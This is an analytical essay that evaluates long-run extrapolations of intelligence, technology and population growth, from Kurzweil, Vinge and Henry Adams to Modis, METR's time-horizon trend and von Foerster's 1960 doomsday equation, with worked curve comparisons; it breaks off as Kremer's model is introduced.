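# Long-run extrapolations of intelligence growth and how they are evaluated

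## The claims and the terms needed to judge them

Long-run extrapolations of intelligence growth are predictions about where rising intelligence, human or artificial, leads over decades, centuries or longer. They extend past trends, such as the falling price of computation or the accelerating pace of invention, far beyond the data. Some writers expect machines that redesign themselves faster than people can follow, some expect technology that would look like magic to us, and a few expect intelligence to rearrange matter across the universe. Critics reply that growth will slow, that physics forbids the later steps, or that nobody could ever check such predictions. The two sides often misunderstand each other because they use the same words for different claims.

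### Kurzweil's six epochs

The most far-reaching version comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who developed early machines for reading print aloud and recognising speech. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divides the history of the universe into six epochs. In each, information is held in a new kind of structure, which is then used to build the next. The first four hold it in the arrangement of atoms and molecules, in DNA, in the neural patterns of brains, and in the hardware and software designs of human technology. Kurzweil places the start of the Singularity in the fifth epoch, when human intelligence merges with that technology. In the sixth, which he titles "The Universe Wakes Up", intelligence spreads out from Earth until it saturates the matter and energy of the cosmos.

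Kurzweil uses "saturate" to mean that matter and energy perform computation as efficiently as physics allows. In his account, the civilisation achieves this in our own neighbourhood first, then expands at the highest speed at which information can travel.

Kurzweil made the cosmic part of the argument before the book, in *The Intelligent Universe* (2002), a talk to a group that included cosmologists. He complained that cosmology treats intelligence as having no bearing on the fate of the universe, and offered asteroids as a counterexample. Large ones have struck Earth every few tens of millions of years and changed the course of evolution, but he expects that we will see the next one coming and destroy it. In such a case, intelligence gets the outcome it chose by using the laws of nature skilfully, without repealing them. Kurzweil concludes that because intelligence grows exponentially, it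 will eventually "trump" the "dumb forces" of cosmology as well.

Kurzweil's asteroid example supports his claim about galaxies less than he suggests. Dealing with an asteroid is plausible because the object is small and a modest effort is enough if made early. For galaxies, he points to machinery working on ever finer scales and to the growth curve, but he doesn't identify a comparable way for a small effort to have a large enough effect.

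His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps all six stages, including the last, cosmic one. It also keeps his two best-known predictions, human-level artificial intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045.

### Where the idea and the word came from

Kurzweil had predecessors. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955, taught that evolution moves toward greater complexity and consciousness and converges on a final state he called the Omega Point. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people argue about the future of AI, cite the essayist Megan O'Gieblyn for strong resemblances between Teilhard's ideas and the later movement, and for a possible direct link. They also describe a less familiar forerunner, the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 generalised the doubling rate of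 coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration". Adams later applied the law to thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a secondhand account of a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann. In the memorial essay *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalls them discussing accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam summarizes the remark without quotation marks, but Kurzweil prints it as von Neumann's own words and takes it to mean that progress is exponential. Ulam wrote only "ever accelerating", which fits several different curves.

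Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used the word "singularity" to name an event. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the idea in print. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes the key passage, in which he predicts that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

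Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the definition that writers since have mostly started from. It defines the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", brought about when technology creates entities with greater than human intelligence. Vinge allowed for four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity. Without it, he thought, we would get only a glut of technical riches, and he noted that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress.

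Kurzweil instead defines the Singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast that human life is irreversibly transformed. He says explicitly that growth rates stay finite. The change would look like a rupture only to people without enhanced minds. By July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was using the word even more loosely. He said that we are now in the singularity and described it as one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point.

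The definition of the Singularity affects what anyone can predict. If Vinge is right that our models fail at the Singularity, nobody before it can forecast what comes after, including the saturation of the universe. Kurzweil writes that he finds it hard, although not impossible, to look past the event horizon, and he trusts human powers of abstraction to manage it. It is safer to reason from physical law, which would bind a superhuman mind as much as ours. A forecaster who cannot guess what such a mind would want may still be able to calculate how fast it could travel, which limits the possible futures without predicting which one will occur.

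### Possible, expected, dated

Three kinds of claim appear in this literature, often within one paragraph. A possibility claim is the claim that known physical law permits some technology or outcome, whether or not anyone ever achieves it. A trajectory claim is the claim that events will lead to that technology or outcome. A dated claim is a trajectory claim with a time attached.

Kurzweil's 2002 talk is a clear example of the slide from a possibility claim to a trajectory claim to a date. He says that intelligence will spread slowly beyond the solar system if nothing can travel faster than light, but that there may be shortcuts, such as wormholes (hypothetical tunnels between distant regions of space). This possibility claim is tentative, since he concedes that nobody has convincingly sent information faster than light. He then makes the trajectory claim that "if there are ways, they'll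 be found", on the grounds that intelligence can master any mechanism that anyone discovers. Finally, he predicts that intelligence will saturate the whole universe within 300 years if light speed is no limit. Kurzweil labels the faster-than-light premise a conjecture and repeats the label, which is more than many forecasters do, but he offers no physical finding to support the move from the possibility claim to the date.

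Kurzweil derives the date of saturation from the growth of computing capacity. He assumes that capacity multiplies by at least 1,000 every decade, and so by 10^90 in thirty decades. The physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that the universe amounts to about 10^90 bits of information, and Kurzweil takes the match to mean that the universe would be saturated by then. But he is comparing a growth factor with a number of bits. The calculation leaves out the starting capacity, which he elsewhere puts at 10^26 calculations per second for human brains alone, and takes no account of distances. It shows only how long capacity would take to grow by a factor of 10^90 if the trend continued uninterrupted.

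The argument for the more famous date of 2045 has the same structure. Its first step is that superhuman machines look physically possible, because brains show that matter can think and electronic circuits switch millions of times faster than neurons. The second step is that we will therefore build them. The third is that they will have transformed human life by 2045, a date extrapolated from the growth of computing power. The second and third steps each need their own evidence.

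Vinge makes all three claims in his 1993 paper and supports each one differently. For the possibility claim, he reports that participants at a 1992 workshop generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological hardware, though a minority thought single neurons might compute so much that the machines of the day were ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. For the trajectory claim, he offers a social argument. He writes that "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets there first. He bases the date largely on the steady improvement of hardware, and would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

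These supports can fail independently. A treaty that worked would weaken the argument from competition without affecting the one from physics. A stall in chip making would delay the predicted date and might have no other effect. Vinge described how the singularity could fail to happen, with hardware curves levelling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the growing complexity of chip design. In 2007 he gave a talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?".

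Logically the three claims are nested. Whatever happens by 2045 happens, and whatever happens was possible, so a disproof of the possibility claim sinks the other two. Support does not travel the other way. A proof that physics permits a machine gives no probability that anyone builds it, and good reasons to expect the machine eventually do not pick out a decade. Nor does a missed date refute the trajectory claim behind it. The year 2025 passed without Adams's line to infinity, and anyone who shares his view of history can simply choose a later year. (Whether that freedom makes such claims unscientific is a separate dispute.)

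### Three shapes of growth

Claims that give a date mostly come from extrapolating growth curves, and three kinds matter: exponential, hyperbolic and logistic. Exponential growth runs at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time never changes. Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads that double every few days on a lake. For months they cover less than 1 percent of the water, and seven more doublings, a factor of 128, cover all of it. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows. In logistic growth, the rate falls as the quantity nears a ceiling, which produces an S-curve.

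The three quantities in the table below all start at 100 and initially grow by 2 percent a year. The exponential one keeps growing at that rate. The hyperbolic one's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size, and the logistic one has a ceiling of 400.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 111 | 111 | 110 |
| 10 | 122 | 125 | 121 |
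| 20 | 149 | 167 | 145 |
| 40 | 223 | 500 | 197 |
| 49 | 266 | 5,000 | 221 |
| 50 | 272 | no finite value | 223 |
| 100 | 739 | – | 331 |
| 200 | 5,460 | – | 394 |

After ten years the three curves differ by less than 4 percent, which is within the error of most historical data. Someone with only those ten years of data could fit any of the curves. Depending on the choice, the projection for year 200 would be a fourfold increase, a fiftyfold increase, or no usable value, because the formula breaks down at about year 50.

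Only the hyperbolic column contains a mathematical singularity, a point where the formula diverges. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before (25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25), so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Kurzweil explains the term with the function 1/x, which grows without bound as x approaches zero, but his own forecast has no such point. He claims exponential growth, and for computing "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Double exponential growth eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential but is still finite at every date. An exponential curve also has no "knee", Kurzweil's term for the stage at which growth turns explosive. The curve has the same shape everywhere, and where the knee seems to fall depends on the scale of the graph.

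The ceiling of an S-curve is hard to estimate from early data. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who says he has probably fitted more logistic curves than anyone in history, fitted one to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected users to level off at around 72 percent, though he called the estimate notional. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 percent and still rising. Adoption is easier to forecast than "technology" or "intelligence" because a share of the population cannot exceed 100 percent, while no one can tell in advance where the ceiling is for the other two.

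### What "intelligence" measures

A curve also needs a quantity on its vertical axis, and writers on this subject use "intelligence" for at least three: computing power, the ability to solve problems, and control over matter. Kurzweil's argument uses all three. His data concern computing power, which he concedes is an "enabling factor" and not the sole determinant of intelligence. He extends the argument to problem-solving by predicting that scientists will reverse engineer the brain and so obtain the software. By the end of the 2002 talk, he is describing control over matter, with intelligence able to "manipulate everything according to its will".

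One of Kurzweil's examples shows how much the choice matters. He imagines scientists who are a million times more intelligent than today's and also think a million times faster, and says an hour would then bring a century of progress. A million hours is about 114 years, so the extra speed alone accounts for the entire century. The greater intelligence adds nothing to the calculation, because no one has a unit for it. The calculation also counts only thinking time, not time spent waiting for experiments to run or factories to be built.

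Vinge saw part of this problem. He called a mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity" and doubted that speed was the main thing, since a dog's mind run at very high speed might live through a thousand years without a single human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind, though he thought it hard to say precisely what that would be like. Fisher and Severini go further and treat intelligence as an abstract concept that depends on the observer's beliefs, because computers already far exceed us at heavy calculation without that settling how intelligent they are. That seems too strong, at least for particular abilities, which people already test. But it is a fair criticism of the long-run arguments, where the measured trend is in one quantity and the conclusion is about another. A trend in computing is relevant evidence for saturation if the term means only that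 matter computes, but it is evidence for a first step at most if the term means that minds steer galaxies.

### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini ask whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, will transform society, which is a narrower question than Kurzweil's. They sort the people who disagree about it into two camps, each with a strong and a weak form of its position.

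Strong transformationalists hold that the transformation is inevitable. They include Vinge, Altman, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Kurzweil, who argues in his law of accelerating returns that evolution and technology speed up by their nature. Weak transformationalists think the transformation is likely but not certain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom exemplifies this view. He argued that a "posthuman" future requires present technological trends to continue and superintelligence to be feasible, and he thought both conditions would probably hold but that neither was guaranteed. Because he separates the possibility claim from the trajectory claim and judges how likely each is, his position is less open to objection than an argument from destiny.

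On the other side, strong skeptics reject long-run extrapolation. The philosopher Margaret Boden doubts that such predictions are worth making while current AI still faces so many obstacles, and the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his own forecast of AI's effects to ten years. The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn also belong to this group, but they attack the possibility claim itself, arguing that we understand intelligence and consciousness too poorly for anyone to construct them. The word "strong" therefore means refusing to forecast the outcome in this camp, but being certain of it in the other.

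Weak skeptics share the transformationalists' method but dispute the result. Modis is the chief example. His research supplied much of the historical data in *The Singularity Is Near*, but he thinks Kurzweil fitted the wrong curve to it, because anything that grows under competition eventually meets a limit and follows an S-curve. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off, and says he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling will take.

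## Trend curves of technology

People argued about where growth levels off long before computers existed. At the start of the twentieth century, Henry Adams tried to calculate the answer using data on coal. Kurzweil and Modis later used data on chips and milestones.

### Henry Adams and the law of squares

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), Adams measured progress by the world's coal output. The useful power obtained from coal had doubled about every ten years from 1840 to 1900, partly because engines got three or four times as much power out of a ton by the end of that period. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could hire 30,000 horsepower for a small sum, and halving that figure for every ten years back to 1835 gave 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough.

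Up to this point Adams was doing ordinary curve fitting, but the rest was guesswork, as he acknowledged. He had no figures for the temperatures industry could command, or for new forces such as radiation, so he assumed they doubled every ten years, as coal had. For the human mind he used a "formula of squares", in which the attraction of each century is the square of the one before, and remarked that "Any other formula would do as well".

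In a 1909 essay, reprinted in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Henry Adams used the formula to date the phases of history, each lasting the square root of the previous one in years. A Religious Phase of 90,000 years gives a Mechanical Phase of 300, which Adams ran from 1600 to 1900. The Electric Phase then lasts about seventeen and a half years, to 1917, and a final "Ethereal Phase" lasts about four, bringing thought to its limit in 1921. The better-known date of 2025 comes from his fallback assumption that the Mechanical Phase lasted 400 years, which makes the next two phases about 20 and 4.5 years long.

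Even if Adams's phases are accepted, his calculation fails because the result depends on the unit of time, and his argument contains no reason to prefer years. In years, the square root of 300 is about 17. In centuries, the same period is 3 and its square root is about 1.73, so the Electric Phase would last until 2073. In months, the phase would end in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay.

Adams left open what would follow the limit. He allowed for a long stationary period of the kind John Stuart Mill had foreseen, and for control of "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale", which is similar to the end of Kurzweil's sixth epoch.

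### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil had much better data than Adams, and he offered a mechanism. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that an evolutionary process uses the methods it has produced so far to produce the next ones, as engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. It counts biological evolution as one such process and technology as its continuation. This feedback makes progress speed up exponentially. In a second feedback, people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which makes the growth rate itself increase.

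Kurzweil accepts the objection that every technology eventually reaches a limit. Each method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve. As one paradigm approaches its plateau, pressure builds for a replacement, which starts a new S-curve from a higher level. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is one of these S-curves, and in 2001 he expected it to end no later than 2019. The law of accelerating returns is his claim that the envelope, the line along the top of all the S-curves, stays exponential.

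Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, plotted by speed per $1,000 in constant dollars. The machines belong to five paradigms: the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. The points curve upward on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would form a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by the time Kurzweil wrote.

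He fits the whole century with one formula. In calculations per second per $1,000, the value for year *t* is

10^(6 × 3.4^((*t* − 1900)/100) − 11).

The growth is called "double" exponential because the year appears in an exponent inside another exponent. The slope of the curve gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900 and 1.2 years in 2000, and would give a little over four months in 2100. Data on twentieth-century machines support the first two figures, but the 2100 figure is based only on the formula.

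The series also changes units where the forecast begins. For 2000 and later, Kurzweil counts the simple operations of a neural network instead of conventional calculations, and he estimates that these are at least 100 times cheaper. He discloses the change and equates its effect to about six years of progress, but it still adds a jump of two orders of magnitude that no machine on the chart had made.

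The curve is based on a simple model, which assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power in use. Together, these assumptions produce exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises. The second assumption is the crucial one because it implies that each advance requires the same amount of computation, however many came before it. If good ideas get harder to find, the model no longer implies exponential growth, and the exponential has to be justified by the data instead.

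Kurzweil also expresses the law in years of progress. He writes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. That total comes from applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate grows smoothly instead, the total is closer to 15,000. The difference hardly matters for his purpose, but it does matter that nobody has defined a year of progress well enough to count one.

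### What holds the envelope up

A succession of S-curves produces exponential growth only if their ceilings rise fast enough. If each new technology arrives twenty years after the last and has a ceiling ten times higher, the envelope (the overall curve across all the technologies) is exponential. But if the technologies arrive on the same schedule with ceilings of 10, 50, 100 and 120, the envelope flattens into an S-curve. Kurzweil's law requires the ceilings to keep rising by at least a constant factor, and whether they do is an empirical question for each field.

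Kurzweil can point to four transitions between paradigms in computing, which is real evidence, but four is a small number from which to infer many more. Outside computing the record is mixed. Kurzweil says his law of accelerating returns applies to all technology and is easiest to measure where information is involved. The LessWrong essay *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near* offers transport as a counterexample, citing four decades without meaningful progress in speed. Engineers could probably build a faster airliner than Concorde, but there would be no market for it, so the next paradigm failed to arrive for economic rather than physical reasons.

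Kurzweil's general answer is that evolutionary processes, unlike rabbits filling a new habitat, don't run out of resources. The resources he means are the growing order of the process itself, since each generation of tools helps make the next, and the variety of the surrounding world, which keeps supplying new options. But he accepts that matter and energy can hold only so much computation, and thinks this limit will become an issue within a couple of centuries.

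### The milestone chart

The computing chart covers one technology over one century. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* extends the law to all of history using lists of major events, such as the first cells, the Cambrian explosion, speech, writing, printing and the computer. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, with both scales logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line from billions of years down to a few. Critics had called Kurzweil's own choice of events subjective, so he combined fifteen lists by different authors, and the points still fell close to a line.

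But almost any list of events that people draw up should produce a straight line like this, whether or not history accelerated. A compiler who knows the recent past in detail and the distant past in outline might pick one event from each of these dates: 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The waits between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a perfect straight line on Kurzweil's logarithmic axes. The compiler could have made the same selection from a history in which equally important things happened every century, by forgetting more of the older ones.

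The chart's geometry also helps produce the trend. The wait after an event cannot exceed the time since that event if the next one on the list has already happened, so every point must lie below the diagonal. Points would fall far below it only if a list included closely spaced events in the remote past, such as five milestones within one million years of the Cambrian. Compilers rarely include such clusters, because geologists cannot resolve them well and readers don't care about them. Combining fifteen lists does not remove the problem if all fifteen compilers choose past events in the same way.

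When the intervals between events shrink in proportion to how long ago the events happened, the series also converges on the date from which the compiler measures their age, normally the present. A list made in 1900 on the same principle would have shown history accelerating towards 1900. Adams used four phases and placed the limit of thought twelve years after his own essay.

The milestone chart cannot measure how fast history accelerated or show where the acceleration leads, but this doesn't mean that acceleration is an illusion. More changed between 1800 and 2000 than in any two centuries of the Stone Age, and the computing data don't depend on anyone's sense of what was important. Korotayev (2024) finds in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* that cosmic development slowed down for a few billion years after the universe began, which is a separate problem for the idea that one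 law has held since the Big Bang.

### Modis fits the other curve

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, used much the same material but reached the opposite forecast. He collected 302 dates from thirteen lists, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and a set by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, and merged them into 28 "canonical" milestones. To turn the dates into quantities, he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If all major milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the time until the next, so milestones followed sooner by another add more complexity.

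He then fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the jumps. The logistic fitted better, with a confidence level of 70 percent against 30 percent for the exponential, and its rate of change peaked at about 1990. After that, great milestones should come further apart, at intervals of 38, 45 and 69 years.

The forecast has weaker statistical support than it suggests. A confidence level of 30 percent is far too high to reject the exponential by the usual standards, and the logistic has an extra adjustable constant that helps it fit. Modis himself appeals to "common sense" as well as the quality of the fit. The most recent data determine where the curve bends, but they are also the sparsest, with only two of the thirteen lists covering the twentieth century. One is Sagan's, which forces events into calendar slots, and the other is Modis's own. Modis chose each of his logarithmic time buckets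 to catch one cluster of events, which brings back some of the selection problem that affects Kurzweil's chart. The fitted curve also implies that we are roughly halfway through the lifetime of the universe, and a list of milestones is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

His common-sense view has some mathematical support. Both fits plot milestones by their number in the sequence, not by year. If jumps grow exponentially with each milestone, each wait is a constant fraction of the previous one, here about 47 percent, and the whole infinite series fits into about 25 years. Plotted against calendar time, the curve is hyperbolic and has a true mathematical singularity. In an update two decades later, Modis dated the next three milestones on the exponential fit to 2008, 2015 and 2018, and reported that none had appeared. By the same arithmetic, all the later ones should have arrived by about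 2020. This rules out that exponential fit, but not Kurzweil's curve for computing, which is plotted against calendar time.

*Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that one can read Modis's sequence either as the first half of a logistic curve or as a run-up to a singularity. Kurzweil's reply, that he and Modis disagree only about when growth will level off, depends on the same ambiguity. Modis needs an independent reason to think the levelling is close. He has offered a few, including that societies rein in runaway trends, as they did with road deaths, but these are analogies and give no date.

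Modis's own forecasts have not held up well. American internet use has passed his 72 percent ceiling by about 20 points, and his peak for the rate of change has moved. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, fits a new logistic to human milestones from the domestication of fire onwards. The peak now falls in the early twenty-first century, with AI as its milestone, and the next, slightly smaller cluster falls around 2050. In 2002 he placed the peak about a decade in the past, and in 2026 he again places it roughly in the present. The new list dates the AI milestone to 2023, 28 years after the internet, which is between the 13 years predicted by the old exponential fit and the 38 predicted by the old logistic.

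### Trends that stop for want of buyers

Some curves end well before they reach a technical limit. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, describes in MIT Technology Review how he used to show sponsors the amount of storage in a $400 iPod: 10 gigabytes in 2002, 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. He would then extend the trend and ask what people might do with all that memory. Doubling every year would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when he wrote the article. The best iPhone on sale that year had 256 gigabytes and cost much more than $400.

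(The data show four doublings in five years, not five. At that pace the extrapolation gives about 41,000 gigabytes, which is still wrong by a factor of 160.)

Brooks argues that iPod capacity stopped growing because 160 gigabytes was already enough for any reasonable person's music, apps, photos and videos. Once buyers stopped wanting more, makers had no reason to supply it. A defender of Kurzweil could fairly answer that capacity is the wrong measure, since his law concerns performance per dollar, and the underlying technology can get cheaper even if a product's capacity stays the same. But forecasts of transformed lives depend on what people build and buy, and iPod capacity was the relevant curve for those forecasts.

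Brooks calls the general habit "exponentialism". He also points out that even Moore's law was less regular than people remember, because its doubling time gradually grew from one year to more than two.

### A current extrapolation

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, publishes the trend that AI forecasters now extend most often. It tracks each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes and gave several doubling times, depending on how far back the fitted data go. Extending each of them for ten years from 320 minutes gives the following horizons.

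| Data fitted | Doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Horizon after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 18.6 | about 250 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 27.9 | about 150,000 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 41.0 | about 1.4 billion years |

These figures are in years of continuous human work, day and night. The results from the longest and shortest windows differ by a factor of more than five million, though they share the same recent data and starting point. If the doubling time over the whole series were 207 days instead of 196, which is also about seven months, the first result would halve to about 125 years.

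Nobody at METR proposes such a projection, and METR's warnings rule it out. In March 2026 it corrected its statistical model, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Lowering the starting value by a fifth barely changes the table. Lowering only the recent end of the line matters more, because it flattens the slope, and ten years of doubling magnifies any change in the slope. METR also warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Starting from 320 minutes, the 89-day trend passes 16 hours in less than five months. METR cannot reliably measure anything beyond that point, and it is unclear what a task that takes a person a billion years would be.

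The short window is better if something changed in 2024 and the change will last, and the long one if the recent burst is temporary. Forecasters can't use the fit to choose between them, because both lines pass close to the recent points. Choosing a window is therefore the important judgement in the forecast, even though the calculation makes it look like a result.

### How far a trend can be trusted

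*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer, Bui and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas for forecasting technology costs, using cost and production records for 62 technologies, from chemicals to transistors. For each past year, the researchers fitted the formulas to the data available up to then and compared the forecasts with the costs that followed. The most accurate was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, came a close second, largely because production tends to grow exponentially. The square root of the logarithmic error rose linearly with the forecasting horizon, at a typical rate of 2.5 percent a year, so the logarithmic error itself grew faster as the horizon lengthened.

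Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, derived the error from a model and tested it on 53 technologies. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by a constant amount, the trend, plus a random shock. In the simplest version, a forecast τ years ahead from *m* years of data has an expected squared error of

σ² × (τ + τ²/*m*),

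where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term is the shocks still to come. The second arises because the forecaster has only estimated the trend, and an error in the slope builds up every year. For horizons longer than the data, the second term is the larger.

With ten years of data and shocks of about 15 percent a year, a forecast is typically off by a factor of 2 after ten years, 8 after forty and about 145 after a hundred. By the same formula, a ten-year forecast based on two years of data has a typical logarithmic error more than 50 percent larger than one based on seven years, if the shocks are the same size.

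This is good support for careful forecasts of cost over a decade or two, and it counts against the view that nobody can extrapolate technology at all. It supports longer forecasts less than it seems to. With a century of data and Kurzweil's horizon of 300 years, the formula gives a typical error of a factor of about 180, which is tiny beside his growth factor of 10^90. The error stays that small only because the model assumes the underlying trend never changes. Shocks push cost above or below the trend line, but the trend never reaches a limit or a point at which buyers have enough.

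## Trend curves of population and world output

Records of population and output go back much further than records of computing, and the date predicted by one forecast based on them has just arrived. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in the *Science* article *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, says the exact day was a joke, because it was Heinz von Foerster's birthday, but the year came from the data. Other writers have since fitted the same kind of curve to world economic output, and some take the results as evidence that a technological singularity is close.

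### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food and space. That assumption leads to the logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people might be different because they can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature. More people would then mean better living conditions and faster growth. They let the growth rate rise with population and fitted the resulting formula to 24 population estimates, running from the time of Christ to 1958:

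*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *N* is world population and *t* is the year. The typical deviation from the estimates was about 7 percent, and the stated error on the date was 5.5 years.

The table compares the formula with actual world populations. The 1960 figure comes from FRED's *Population, Total for World*, which carries World Bank data. The 2000 and 2020 figures come from Worldometer, and the 2026 figure is the UN projection for July in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

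| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | 14% | 1.0% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.30 | 114% | 0.8% |

The forecast held up well for three decades. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates population's fall behind the formula to around 1993, while Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead in 1994. Actual and predicted populations were so close by then that the choice of population series could account for the difference.

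The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.2 percent in 1962 and 1963 according to Our World in Data, when the formula called for only about 1.5 percent. Population therefore built up a lead over the formula that slower growth did not erase until the 1990s. A check against head counts in 1987 would have supported the forecast, a quarter of a century after growth stopped accelerating. Trend forecasts that depend on acceleration are better checked against growth rates, which show the break sooner.

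Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. SciTechDaily reports that the global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, and Worldometer gives 2.24 children per woman for 2025. Von Foerster and colleagues had recommended almost exactly these changes, halving the birth rate and reducing the average family to a little over two children. They thought this would take a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", but it happened without any such global mechanism.

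Whether the forecast was wrong depends on how one reads it. The subtitle says that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two millennia, and this statement isn't false just because population stopped growing that way. But the article also says that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", which sounds like a prediction of when it will happen. It defends this confidence by pointing out that the extrapolation reaches only 4 percent beyond the last observation. That is true in years, but the extrapolated population runs from under three billion to infinity, a range no data set could cover.

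The date was also less certain than an error of 5.5 years suggests, because a later date with a different exponent fits nearly as well. Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 gives a reasonable fit.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

The doomsday equation is hyperbolic, although press reports as the date passed, such as UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), described the forecast as exponential growth. A short calculation shows why the equation reaches infinity.

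Take the simplest case, in which the growth rate is proportional to size:

d*N*/d*t* = *N*²/*C*,

with *C* a constant. Now consider 1/*N* instead of *N*. Its rate of change is −(1/*N*²) × d*N*/d*t*, which equals −1/*C*. So 1/*N* falls by the same amount every year, and anything that falls steadily hits zero on a definite date. When 1/*N* is zero, *N* is infinite. Calling that date *t*ₛ gives *N* = *C*/(*t*ₛ − *t*), a hyperbola.

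The growth rate need not rise in full proportion to size. Suppose it rises as *N* to the power *B*, where *B* is any positive number. The same method shows that the time left until divergence is

1 / (*B* × current growth rate).

With *B* = 1 and growth of 2 percent, the singularity is 50 years away. With *B* = 0.01, it is 5,000 years away. It disappears only if *B* is zero or negative. Even a small positive feedback therefore produces a mathematical singularity if it continues forever, which no real process has to do.

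*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola as an approximation that holds while the feedback is weak, and notes that it fails close to the singular date, where the feedback is strong. The exact solution would also diverge, and even sooner, because the growth rate in the equation being approximated rises exponentially with population.

### Kremer's mechanism

The coalitions argument explains little about how extra people speed up growth. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a more specific mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), based on two assumptions.

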